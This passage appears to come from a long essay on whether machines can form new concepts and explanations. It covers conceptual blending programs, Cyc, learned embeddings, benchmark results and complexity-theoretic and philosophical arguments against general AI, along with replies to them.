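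*The horse-bird creature generation experiment* (Pereira and Cardoso, 2003) describes Divago, a program that blends two hand-drawn networks of concepts, one for a horse and one for a bird. Divago first pairs concepts that have similar places in the two networks. One set of pairs matched running with flying and the mane with feathers, but also the horse's leg with the bird's eye. For each pair, the blend can take the horse's version, the bird's, both or neither. Even if the only choice were to keep or drop each concept, two networks of twenty concepts would allow 2⁴⁰ blends, about a trillion. Divago therefore starts with a hundred blends, scores them on criteria such as whether their parts fit a familiar pattern, recombines the better ones with some random changes, and repeats.

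The first goal was Pegasus, which Pereira and Cardoso defined as a horse with two wings that can fly. They found that their general measures of a good blend might produce interesting results "but only by chance a pegasus". They had to add a query that specified flight and required Divago to keep the horse's features. A specific enough query did find Pegasus, but they admit that anyone who can write such a query hardly needs the search. When they asked only for something that flies, Divago met the request every time, though the rest of the creature was not necessarily coherent.

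Mednick's definition required a combination to be useful, but the distance between two ideas does not measure usefulness. Divago could make a vast number of combinations, and a person had to specify which one was worth having. A programmer could add a better test of value, as Lenat tried to do with AM's heuristics, but the network itself does not provide one.

### What a link means

William Woods, who worked at the same company as Quillian, thought researchers had not settled what their networks meant. Woods (1975), in *What's in a Link*, describes a node with one link to "telephone" and another to "black". The node might stand for the idea of a black telephone, or it might mean that telephones are black, either all of them or only some. Links are ambiguous too. "John → *height* → 6 feet" and "John → *hit* → Mary" look alike, but the first gives the value of an attribute and the second reports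 an event. People can tell the difference from the words, but a program needs separate instructions for each kind of link.

In the benzene example, the link from "organic molecule" to "string" could be part of the definition of an organic molecule or a claim about organic molecules that might be false. A ring-shaped organic molecule is a contradiction if the link is a definition, but a discovery if it is a claim. Woods wanted networks to mark this distinction. He thought the work was valuable and was proposing repairs, and later designers answered much of his complaint by defining their links in formal logic.

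The designer's choice of vocabulary is harder to repair. Woods discusses an earlier program by Robert Lindsay that stored families only as parents and their children. The program could work out who was whose uncle, but it had no good way to store the sentence "Harry is John's uncle", because it had to place Harry as a brother of either John's father or John's mother. A designer who notices this can add "uncle" as a concept, but can't do the same for concepts that nobody has thought of yet. Pereira and Cardoso ran into a similar limit. They left out Pegasus's white colour because Divago would have needed to know about ancient Greece and the association of white with purity.

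### Cyc

Lenat's solution was to put in as much common sense as possible. In 1984, after AM and Eurisko, he started Cyc, which combined a network of concepts with rules in formal logic, so it tests hand-built knowledge in general more than spreading activation. Examples of its contents in Lenat (1995) include that you have to be awake to eat, and that each half of a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such things out because their readers already know them.

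*Obituary for Cyc* (mjtsai blog, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project. Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would start learning by reading and by running its own experiments. Quillian had already failed at learning from text. In 1986 Lenat estimated that entering the knowledge would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the total after forty years at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, with "no evidence of its general intelligence". Liu adds that the company's secrecy made matters worse.

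By 2016, Cyc's practical uses included selecting patients and detecting insider trading, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus argues that getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it, which was Lenat's goal, "still must be done", even if not with Cyc.

Cyc ended up with more than a hundred times the minimum number of rules in Lenat's estimate, and the promised breakthrough never came, so a shortage of rules is a poor explanation for its failure. Scaruffi (2018) gives a better explanation in *Intelligence is not Artificial*, which is that nobody ever found an adequate way to represent human knowledge. Even so, one failed project cannot prove that common sense is impossible to write down.

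### Relations learned from text

A language model does not need a hand-built network. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which training adjusts along with the model's other parameters. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists. A common measure of the similarity between two lists, *a* and *b*, is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

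Here |a| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In an invented example with two numbers per list, "snake" is (3, 4) and "rope" is (4, 3), so their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. If "invoice" is (4, −3), its cosine with "snake" is 0. The cosine measures how closely two words are related, and nobody has to label the relation. The model also adjusts each list to fit the surrounding words, so "plant" gets different numbers in a sentence about factories than in one about gardens, whereas Quillian's coder had to number such senses by hand.

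This largely answers the objections about the hand-built store and the fixed vocabulary. As early as 2021, *Visual Conceptual Blending with Large-scale Language and Vision Models* reported that large learned models were much better than traditional knowledge bases at associating concepts in similes. A model can also represent a concept with a list of numbers that falls between the lists for existing words, so it is not restricted to concepts that have names.

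Woods's objection still partly holds. A cosine of 0.96 doesn't show whether snakes look like ropes or eat them, so the model has to work out the relation when it writes. Current models can often do this. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave 35 models random pairs of things and asked for a chain of true statements connecting them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 connected radio to the Milky Way through the song "Vincent", Vincent van Gogh and the swirls in *The Starry Night*. Quillian's program also looked for paths of this kind, but no designer had supplied the links Claude used.

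The models also had to find analogies and blends, and 75 people tried the same tasks. The table gives the share of valid answers:

| Task | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 59.0% | 22.1% |
| Analogy | 53.4% | 32.9% |
| Blend | 43.4% | 12.8% |

The people were online recruits, and a skipped question counted as a failure, so the comparison does not show how models compare with inventive people. Other language models judged the answers. When a panel of three judges was unanimous, human raters agreed with it 75% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but blending was the hardest task for both people and models.

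The hard part was finding an abstraction that fits both things. Once a model had one, it described a coherent blend 97.1% of the time. For photosynthesis and bread, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a porous carbohydrate matrix with air pockets made by living gas exchange, which fits only the bread. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only leading model to succeed, proposing an activating agent that makes an inert substance rise into a structured, energy-rich product. Kekulé's daydream also relied on such an abstraction, a closed loop that fits both a snake and a molecule.

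These tests measure what models produce and do not reveal how they store concepts. Walid Saba, in Communications of the ACM's *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, argues that the concepts in a neural network are not well defined, because they are determined by similarity, which leads to an infinite regress without some notion of identity. He concludes that language models cannot plan and that AI will never replace programmers. Models now plan and carry out long programming tasks, so whatever is wrong with their concepts does not have the consequences he inferred. Quillian's network also defined every concept by its relations to others, and its searches still ended.

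The objection about judgement still applies, although language models can supply some judgement, as they did in scoring these tests, and more than Divago's measures could provide. Schapiro and colleagues chose the pairs, so the tests did not require a model to identify which concepts were worth combining. Asked to blend Adam Smith with bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 invented a "market colony" that coordinates through local signals and evolves its own exchange protocols. The judges were asked whether the idea was coherent and drew on both sources, but not whether an economist or a biologist would find it useful.

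## Whether general intelligence is too complex to compute or model

The objections to logic and semantic networks concern particular ways of building a machine, but some critics argue that general intelligence is too complex for any method. One of their arguments is that learning to behave like a person would take more steps than any computer could perform. The other is that nobody can model a brain mathematically well enough to build a working copy. Some biologists add that nobody can list in advance what an object might be good for.

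### Computing time

Computer scientists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size of the input, n. Suppose one method needs n³ steps and another needs 2ⁿ. For n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would finish the n³ method in a thousandth of a second and the 2ⁿ method in about 40 trillion years. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, and intractable otherwise.

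Many problems are believed to be intractable, with good evidence but no proof. The best-known are the NP-hard problems. A fast method for any one of them would also quickly solve every puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting lessons into a school timetable. Researchers have searched for decades without finding such a method, and most computer scientists think none exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

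### Dr Ingenia's problem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to AI with a theorem. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, trying to build a human-like system by machine learning under ideal conditions. The training examples contain no errors, and each pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. They also grant that the mind is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists.

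The goal is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n is the length of a situation's description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might show ten of them, a random choice is right 1% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success stays above a similar limit.

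The proof shows that a fast solution to this problem would also solve another one, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In that problem, the input is a supply of strings of zeros and ones, each with a label that is either 0 or 1. There is also a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. A 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara implies that this is intractable, on standard assumptions. The rest of the argument runs as follows:

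1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method on them.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, the labels follow a rule. If it doesn't, they almost certainly have no such rule.
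5. The method therefore solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

The testing does not take long. For example, an advantage of one percentage point over a coin toss shows up after roughly ten thousand trials.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human only in undemanding tests. They add that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way of making and joining the pieces would also be a fast way of making the whole.

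### Worst cases and particular cases

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the problem is in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method was supposed to learn how people behave, and the labelled strings have nothing to do with people. A method could be excellent at learning human behaviour and still be useless on those strings. The proof works only if the method can learn from any data that a fast program could generate, an assumption made in the appendix to the theorem. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn every short, fast rule from examples, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s.

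Results of this kind concern the worst case. Suppose a host has 100 possible guests and a set of conditions such as "Anna, Ben or Carla must come". There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible guest lists, and no known method is fast for every set of conditions. But if the host has only a few conditions, almost any large party will satisfy them, so a typical set may be easy even though the worst sets are hard. And if every condition involves just two people, no set is hard. Given "not both Anna and Ben" and "Ben or Carla", inviting Anna rules out Ben, so Carla has to come. A program can follow such chains quickly. To show that a particular host's problem is hard, someone would have to examine that host's conditions.

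Learning from examples works the same way. There are about 10³⁰ black-and-white pictures on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. Suppose each picture is labelled by whether most of its squares are white. A learner that starts by counting white squares will pick up this rule after a handful of examples. Now suppose the label is instead one digit of the picture's cryptographic hash, a calculation designed so that changing a single square scrambles the result. A short, fast program can compute this label too, but a million examples would not help anyone guess the next one. A method that learned every rule that a short, fast program can compute would have to learn both, but its failure on the hash would not make the first rule any harder to learn.

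Guerzhoy points out that replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, would not change the mathematics. Neural networks learned to label those photographs well in 2012, so either the proof has a flaw or it does not show what its title suggests.

Human behaviour is one particular case, and how hard it is to learn depends on its structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, which excludes most conceivable data. The difficulty also depends on the learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others. Convolutional networks, the type that succeeded on ImageNet, are good at photographs because they detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. Nobody knows whether an equally suitable bias exists for human behaviour as a whole, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have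 shown that machines can learn it.

One defence of the theorem is that Dr Ingenia has an easier job than any real engineer, so the real problem must be at least as hard. But the proof also makes the job harder, because it requires success on arbitrary data. A better defence would be that human behaviour contains the hard cases. A person can work out a hash with pencil and paper, so a complete record of human behaviour would include some hashes. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the record also includes the person's intermediate steps. If it leaves them out, the task may be impossible but uninteresting, like predicting messages that someone has encrypted with a secret key. A language model that can run code can also avoid the problem by looking up the definition of the hash and calculating it.

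The blog post *10 quick takes about AGI* dismisses the whole approach, on the grounds that complexity theory mostly concerns fully general solutions and so sets no practical bounds on AI or people. That is too strong, since online banking relies on codes that nobody can break in a reasonable time, and greater intelligence might not help break them. But such limits apply to people as much as to machines, so they cannot show that machines will fall short of people.

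### Children, evolution and present systems

Van Rooij and colleagues' reading of the theorem makes child development hard to explain, because a child also learns human-like behaviour from a limited number of examples. The theorem assumes that thinking is computation, so the child's brain must be running some learning method, and it finishes within about twenty years. The natural explanation is that evolution has prepared children's brains for the task, so they do not have to cope with arbitrary data. But this amounts to saying that a good enough inductive bias makes the problem tractable.

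Evolution raises a similar difficulty. The theorem is about learning from samples of behaviour, which evolution did not do, but the paper presenting it draws the broader conclusion that creating human-level cognition is intractable. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that physical processes on Earth have created human-level cognition. If no physical process can do this in a reasonable time, then either P = NP or human beings are an exponentially unlikely accident. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such an accident. A simpler explanation is that the task is not intractable.

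Present AI systems also perform better than van Rooij and colleagues claim. They say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's very low standard of beating chance by a small margin. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would predict the next token correctly once in 100,000 times by chance, but in ordinary human writing it does so far more often. No finite result can refute a theorem about growth, because the situations can always get longer, but current models already read inputs hundreds of pages long.

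The prediction that AI will always be "wrong in exponentially many situations" is also weaker than it sounds. If 100 bits describe each situation, there are about 10³⁰ possible situations, so an AI or a person who made one mistake in a million would be wrong in about 10²⁴ of them.

In any case, the theorem is about imitating people, and a machine could have new ideas without resembling a person. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that ChatGPT supplied the main step in solving Erdős Problem #1196, a 60-year-old question about sets of numbers. The proof does not depend on whether ChatGPT resembles a human mathematician.

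### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

A computer with unlimited time would not answer Landgrebe and Smith, because they think the obstacle is a lack of suitable mathematics. In simplified form, they argue:

1. A general AI must be at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
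4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So a general AI is impossible.

They apply the same reasoning to animals, and say that nobody will ever engineer a machine with the general abilities of a crow.

They contrast complex systems with systems that follow strict rules, whose behaviour can be predicted almost exactly. A complex system's next step depends on more than the last step or two, and averaging over time or space loses information that matters. They count fluid turbulence among the simplest examples. Conversation is a much harder one, since a reply may depend on a remark from an hour ago or on who has just walked into the room.

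Much of the dispute depends on what a machine must do to count as "at least as intelligent" as a person. Landgrebe and Smith say that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people in complex tasks, and that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. Rapaport objects that people do not meet this standard either. They crash cars, miss puns and misjudge emergencies. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine would only have to fall within it. Companies already run driverless taxis on public streets without a mathematical proof that they are reliable.

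**Emulation.** Rapaport also denies that copying the brain is the only way to achieve general intelligence. He distinguishes emulation, in which a machine goes through the same steps as a person, from simulation, in which it only has to get the same results. A pocket calculator adds correctly without copying anything in a bookkeeper's brain. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that outplayed people at Go, did not emulate a Go player's brain either. Landgrebe and Smith call it a stunning achievement, but reply that its method works only in confined settings with fixed rules. This is a reasonable point about AlphaGo, but it leaves open how far other methods can go without emulating a brain.

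Forecasting what a particular system will do is different from building something that behaves in the same way. For example, a one-line program can start with a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. If two starting numbers differ by a millionth, the gap roughly doubles each time, so after about twenty rounds the two sequences are usually unrelated. Someone who has measured the starting number to six decimal places cannot forecast the thirtieth result, but the program still produces sequences of the same kind. Landgrebe and Smith warn that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". That is a good reason not to trust long-range forecasts of one person's behaviour, but a machine does not have to forecast anyone's behaviour to think.

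They could answer that we know the rule in this example but not the brain's. Neuroscience gives them some support. Researchers have looked for reliable links between brain measurements and behaviour for nearly two centuries, and Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, suggests that complexity may be one reason they have found so few. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to build a mind by first working out how the brain produces behaviour, but engineers can train a neural network without knowing the rule in advance.

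Landgrebe and Smith say that artificial general intelligence is impossible in the mathematical sense, just as it is impossible for a program to decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That result is proved by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Rapaport finds no comparable proof in their book. Landgrebe and Smith argue instead that modelling general intelligence would take new mathematics, that this would have to be an even bigger advance than the calculus, and that physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. Rapaport replies that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined the calculus either. He adds that the textbook on complex systems they rely on most describes such systems as algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody can understand them. Landgrebe and Smith's comparison with perpetual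 motion machines is therefore misleading, because a perpetual motion machine would break a well-tested law of physics.

**The brain as a complex system.** Rapaport is willing to accept that the brain is a complex system, but he notes that his opponents come close to defining complex systems as those that nobody can model predictively. That definition makes it trivial that complex systems resist modelling, so they need to show that the brain is complex in this sense. Even then, it would not follow that thinking cannot be modelled, because the brain also regulates breathing and heartbeat, and a theory of reasoning may be able to leave out most of the brain's biology.

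Landgrebe and Smith's argument limits what engineers can design. It is not meant to rule out human intelligence, since nobody designed the brain. But parents make new brains without any mathematical model of them, so a process can produce a complex system that nobody understands. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no artificial process can do the same. They also have to explain how people act in a complex world. If that required a complete model of the world, people could not do it either, because their knowledge is always partial. Rapaport thinks that partial models are useful as well as unavoidable, because a mind that attended to everything could never decide what to do.

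Landgrebe and Smith describe mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general AI, which gives their argument a clear test. The first edition of their book, which came out shortly before ChatGPT, has a section titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". They argued that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any conversation. They expected machines to answer a cry for help with routine questions and to misunderstand puns, among other failures. Current language models usually handle both. These models also take account of everything said so far in a conversation, up to a high limit, so the point about the last step or two does not apply to them.

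The argument was supposed to hold for every type of model, but it was wrong about the case it covered in most detail. None of this proves that general AI is possible, and a defender of the argument could always ask for mastery of every conceivable conversation. Rapaport's forecast was also partly wrong. In 2024 he thought that language models lacked any real ability to reason or plan, but they now carry out long programming tasks that require both.

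### The uses of a screwdriver

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman base a different argument on affordances in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). Affordances are the opportunities and obstacles that things present to someone with a goal. A screwdriver can drive a screw, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door, scrape putty off a window or, when tied to a stick, serve as a fishing spear.

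They argue that these uses have no definite number, because they depend on what else is around and what somebody wants. The uses also have no natural order, so no rule leads from one to the next. Knowing that a screwdriver can open a paint tin, for example, doesn't let anybody deduce that it can be made into a fishing spear. They conclude that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver. From this they infer that algorithms cannot discover new uses, and that general intelligence is out of reach for AI in its present, algorithmic form. In their view, living things can discover new uses because they have to keep themselves alive and so have goals of their own.

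Making a list of uses is the easy part. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10⁸⁰ possible strings of twenty words. A program could in principle print them all, and they would include a description of nearly every use that anyone will ever think of. Almost everything else on the list would be nonsense, and the difficulty is recognising the descriptions that would work. Roli and his colleagues do not show that a program can never do this.

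A system may be unable to list every use of an object and still find a new one. Gödel's theorem implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without including some falsehoods, but programs still prove new theorems. People cannot list every use of a screwdriver either. Someone who needs to open a paint tin may notice that the job takes something thin and stiff, remember that a screwdriver is both, and try it. This is a guess followed by a test, so it does not require a deduction. A program can also make such guesses and test them in a simulation or with a robot arm.

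The argument is stronger against programs with a fixed stock of concepts, such as Pereira and Cardoso's horse-and-bird program. A robot that stores screwdrivers only as tools for turning screws will never produce the idea of fishing with one, while a model that has learned from text about handles, leverage, spears and fish is better equipped to do so.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can exempt people from their argument only by supposing that organisms do something no algorithm can. If so, Deutsch's premise that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system must be false, at least for living things. If the premise is true, their argument applies to brains as well, and would falsely imply that nobody has ever found a second use for a screwdriver.

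Present systems provide some evidence against the claim, of varying quality. A language model can list many uses for a screwdriver, but this is weak evidence because people have written about screwdrivers at length. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are more informative, because the player has to find out what each control does by trying it, and GPT-6 Astra kept notes on what it found. But the designers had decided in advance what the controls could do and what counted as winning. A harder test would be to give a robot a box of unfamiliar objects and a practical problem that its designers had not considered.

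## Whether prediction from data can yield new explanations

A program that finds a new use for a screwdriver has to guess the use before testing it. Several critics doubt that machine learning can supply such guesses, because it trains systems to predict, and people can predict things they cannot explain. Babylonian astronomers used a repeating cycle in their records to forecast lunar eclipses, without knowing that the Earth's shadow causes them. The critics think an explanation, meaning an account of why something is so, has to come from somewhere other than the records.

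### Conjecture and criticism

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists guess theories, which he called conjectures, rather than derive them from observations. In his view, they then look for faults in a conjecture by argument and experiment, and observations can refute it.

Deutsch believes that all human learning works this way. Suppose an early human watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and put dry kindling in it. To copy this usefully, the watcher has to guess that the other person wants to make a fire. Most first guesses are wrong, so the watcher also needs a way to correct them. Bayesian updating, a rule for changing probabilities as evidence comes in, might do this, but Deutsch objects that it "cannot generate novel guesses" and can only adjust existing guesses or choose among them.

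In his 2012 essay, Deutsch also gave an example against induction, the inference of a general pattern from observed cases. He had seen thousands of calendars, all for years beginning with "19", yet he was not surprised when 2000 arrived. This is a fair objection to a program that has seen only those calendars. A program that had also seen page numbers go from 199 to 200 could have predicted the change from past data. Deutsch could still ask why the program would apply the same rule to years as to page numbers.

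### A hypothesis that nobody listed

Deutsch's point about Bayesian updating is easy to check with numbers. Someone wakes up to a wet street and considers three explanations: rain, a street-cleaning lorry and a burst pipe. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after some evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence, and P(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. P(E) is the sum of P(E | H) × P(H) over all the hypotheses. In this case the evidence is that the roofs of the parked cars are dry:

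| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of dry roofs | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Lorry | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Burst pipe | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The products add up to 0.36, and dividing each product by that total gives the last column. Rain drops from first place to last.

In fact, the sea flooded the street overnight, and there is seaweed in the gutter. If each of the three hypotheses gives seaweed a probability of one in 10,000, finding it does not change their probabilities. Leaving the flood off the list amounts to giving it a probability of 0, which no evidence can raise because 0 times anything is 0.

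A careful statistician would assign a few percent probability to "something else". To update that probability, she has to estimate how likely seaweed would be if "something else" were true, which is hard without knowing what it is. She may learn from the calculation that her list of explanations is incomplete, but she still has to think of the sea as an explanation herself.

### Abduction

Erik Larson, a specialist in language processing who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, calls this missing step abduction. He too uses the example of a wet street, in FARSIGHT's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Myth?*. Deduction leads from rain to wet streets, but someone who sees wet streets has to guess the cause, which may be rain or a broken fire hydrant. Larson argues that machine learning relies on induction, which cannot handle novelty because it depends on what has already happened. He does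 not think general AI is impossible, since nature has produced general intelligence, but he thinks the field lacks something essential.

His example shows only the easier kind of abduction. Rain and broken hydrants are familiar causes, which language models are good at suggesting. Kekulé's ring structure for benzene was harder to propose because no chemist yet counted a ring among the possible structures.

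In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap to new axioms, though he grants that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. His example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Newton's theory was already so accurate that a system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. The theory's one known failure was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet called Vulcan.

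Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed lift accelerating through deep space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor reaches them all at the same moment, as if they were falling on Earth. Einstein guessed that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing. Zahavy thinks a machine would need a simulated physical world to experiment in before it could make such a guess.

He concedes that, given Einstein's assumptions, a current model could plausibly derive the theory and might avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. It might also detect that a fixed speed of light contradicts Newton's absolute time. But a contradiction between two successful theories is a sign that something is wrong, so a program that looks for contradictions would not need to wait for a bad prediction. An object's resistance to being pushed also matches the pull of gravity on it to one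 part in a billion, which is a coincidence in Newton's theory. A program that prefers short descriptions would favor replacing two quantities that are always equal with one.

Zahavy answers that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight, because developing it involved abandoned equations and unfamiliar geometry. That makes the theory hard to find, but it does not show that language models are structurally unable to find it. Zahavy also says that the ARC puzzles require an abductive leap, since a few pairs of grids are too little data for induction, and the best AI systems now solve most of them. He notes, though, that these puzzles do not require physical intuition.

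### The evidence against flying machines

Felin and Holweg argue in *Theory Is All You Need* that a system that predicts from past data must match its beliefs to the evidence so far, while a theorist is sometimes right to hold beliefs that contradict it. Their main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that a flying machine was impossible, since no bird heavier than 50 pounds can fly, and turkeys and bustards already struggle to take off. The physicist Lord Kelvin said he had "not the slightest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation. The German pioneer Otto Lilienthal died attempting to fly in 1896. In 1903, after Samuel Langley's machine failed in front of a crowd, the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one and ten million years, about ten weeks before the Wright brothers flew.

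Wilbur Wright wrote in 1900 that he was "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". LeConte had compared the weights of birds, but this belief led the brothers to collect different data, such as how birds held their wings in a turn. They divided flight into three problems (lift, propulsion and steering), tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and found that some of Lilienthal's figures for lift were too high. Felin and Holweg conclude that new data often comes from a belief that existing data does not support.

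They admit that they picked the example with hindsight, and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is deluded or ahead of its time. The evidence against flight was also weaker than it looked. LeConte's birds showed a limit on muscles and feathers, not on engines, and each crash was evidence mainly against the design that had crashed. Someone who had considered the hypothesis that a heavy machine can fly if its builders solve lift, propulsion and steering could have given it a fair probability without ignoring any evidence. The Wrights had a better hypothesis than LeConte, so the example supports Deutsch's point more than it supports defying data.

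Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. They say it would call Galileo deluded, because far more texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe than put the Sun there. This assumes that a language model repeats the most common view in its training texts. But its predictions depend on the text so far, so it could continue a treatise by Copernicus with more arguments for his theory. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a model for forecasting planetary positions correctly rather than for repeating popular opinions. Kepler's 1627 tables used Sun-centred orbits and were more accurate than the older ones.

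### A method that leaves nothing out

The strongest reply to Deutsch is that a Bayesian can start with every hypothesis that a computer could express. Ray Solomonoff, who attended the Dartmouth summer school, published a way to do this in 1964. He treated the observations so far as a string of zeros and ones, x, and each hypothesis as a program that prints a string. The total weight of x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

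where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. A suitable programming language keeps the total from exceeding 1. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / M(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added.

Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose the data so far is 01 repeated fifty times. One program, 20 bits long, prints 01 forever. Another, 30 bits long, prints 01 fifty times and then only zeros. Both fit the data, but the shorter one has 1,024 (2¹⁰) times the weight, so the method predicts that the pattern will continue. If only zeros follow, the shorter program drops out of the sum and the longer one contributes most to the prediction.

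Every computable hypothesis has a starting probability above 0, so none is left out as the flood was. If the true rule is a program of 1,000 bits, its starting probability is only 2^(−1000), but the data can never eliminate it. The method will therefore give the correct next bit a probability of one half or less on at most 1,000 occasions, however long the data continues.

Nobody can run this method, because adding up the weights requires knowing which programs print something that begins with x. Some programs run for a long time before printing the next bit, and others run forever without printing it. No general procedure can distinguish these cases, for the same reason that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Running more programs for longer raises the estimate of M(x) towards the true value, but there is no general way to calculate how far below that value it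 still is. A time limit for each program would remove this problem but leave about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits to try.

Solomonoff's method refutes the claim that Bayesian updating must leave hypotheses out, but it assumes unlimited computation. Deutsch describes the quest for understanding as a search through a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively, though he denies that the search can have a fixed goal. The dispute is therefore about how a practical learner finds good hypotheses.

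A language model is one such learner. It gives some probability to every possible next token, so it gives some probability to every hypothesis that can be written down. Suppose a new idea takes fifty tokens to state. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one tenth, it will produce the statement once in 10⁵⁰ attempts on average. If the probability is nine tenths, it will do so about once in 200 attempts. Training can therefore turn a hopeless search into an easy one, but whether it does so for new explanations has to be tested by experiment.

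### One set of predictions, two explanations

A learner could still find the best predictions and miss the explanation. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light waves, and found no sign of it. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink in the direction they move through it, which would cancel the effect. Einstein's special relativity of 1905 did without the ether. Both accounts use the same formula for the time t′ on a moving clock:

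t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here t and x are the time and place of an event for an observer at rest, v is the speed of the clock and c is the speed of light. Henri Poincaré called t′ a fictitious time, according to Zahavy, while Einstein said it was simply time. A system that only scores predictions has no basis for choosing between these readings, although one that also favors short theories might drop an ether that nobody can detect.

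*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested whether a small OpenAI language model, with 20 billion parameters, can recognise this kind of reinterpretation. The model had to pick the reinterpretation from each of five pairs of rival accounts. Three pairs came from the history of science, including Einstein and Lorentz, and the researchers made up the other two. The model was right 87% of the time with the original names, but 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the researchers renamed every term. It still recognised relativity every time, because the formula was still recognisable.

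Memory of famous episodes explains some of this drop, but probably not all of it, because accuracy also fell from 83% to 25% on the two made-up pairs, which have no history to remember. Meaningful names show a reader what a theory is about, so a physicist might also struggle without them. The test used only sixty trials and a small model, so the result is only a reason for caution about treating a model's account of Einstein as evidence that it could have done what Einstein did.

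### What predicting experts requires

Predicting expert text is more demanding than predicting calendars. The most reliable way to predict the last line of an engineer's calculation in an unfamiliar book is to do the calculation. Likewise, a system that predicted a good physicist's next paragraph very well might have to model what the physicist is reasoning about. The weakness of this reply is that training may find a less demanding method that works nearly as well.

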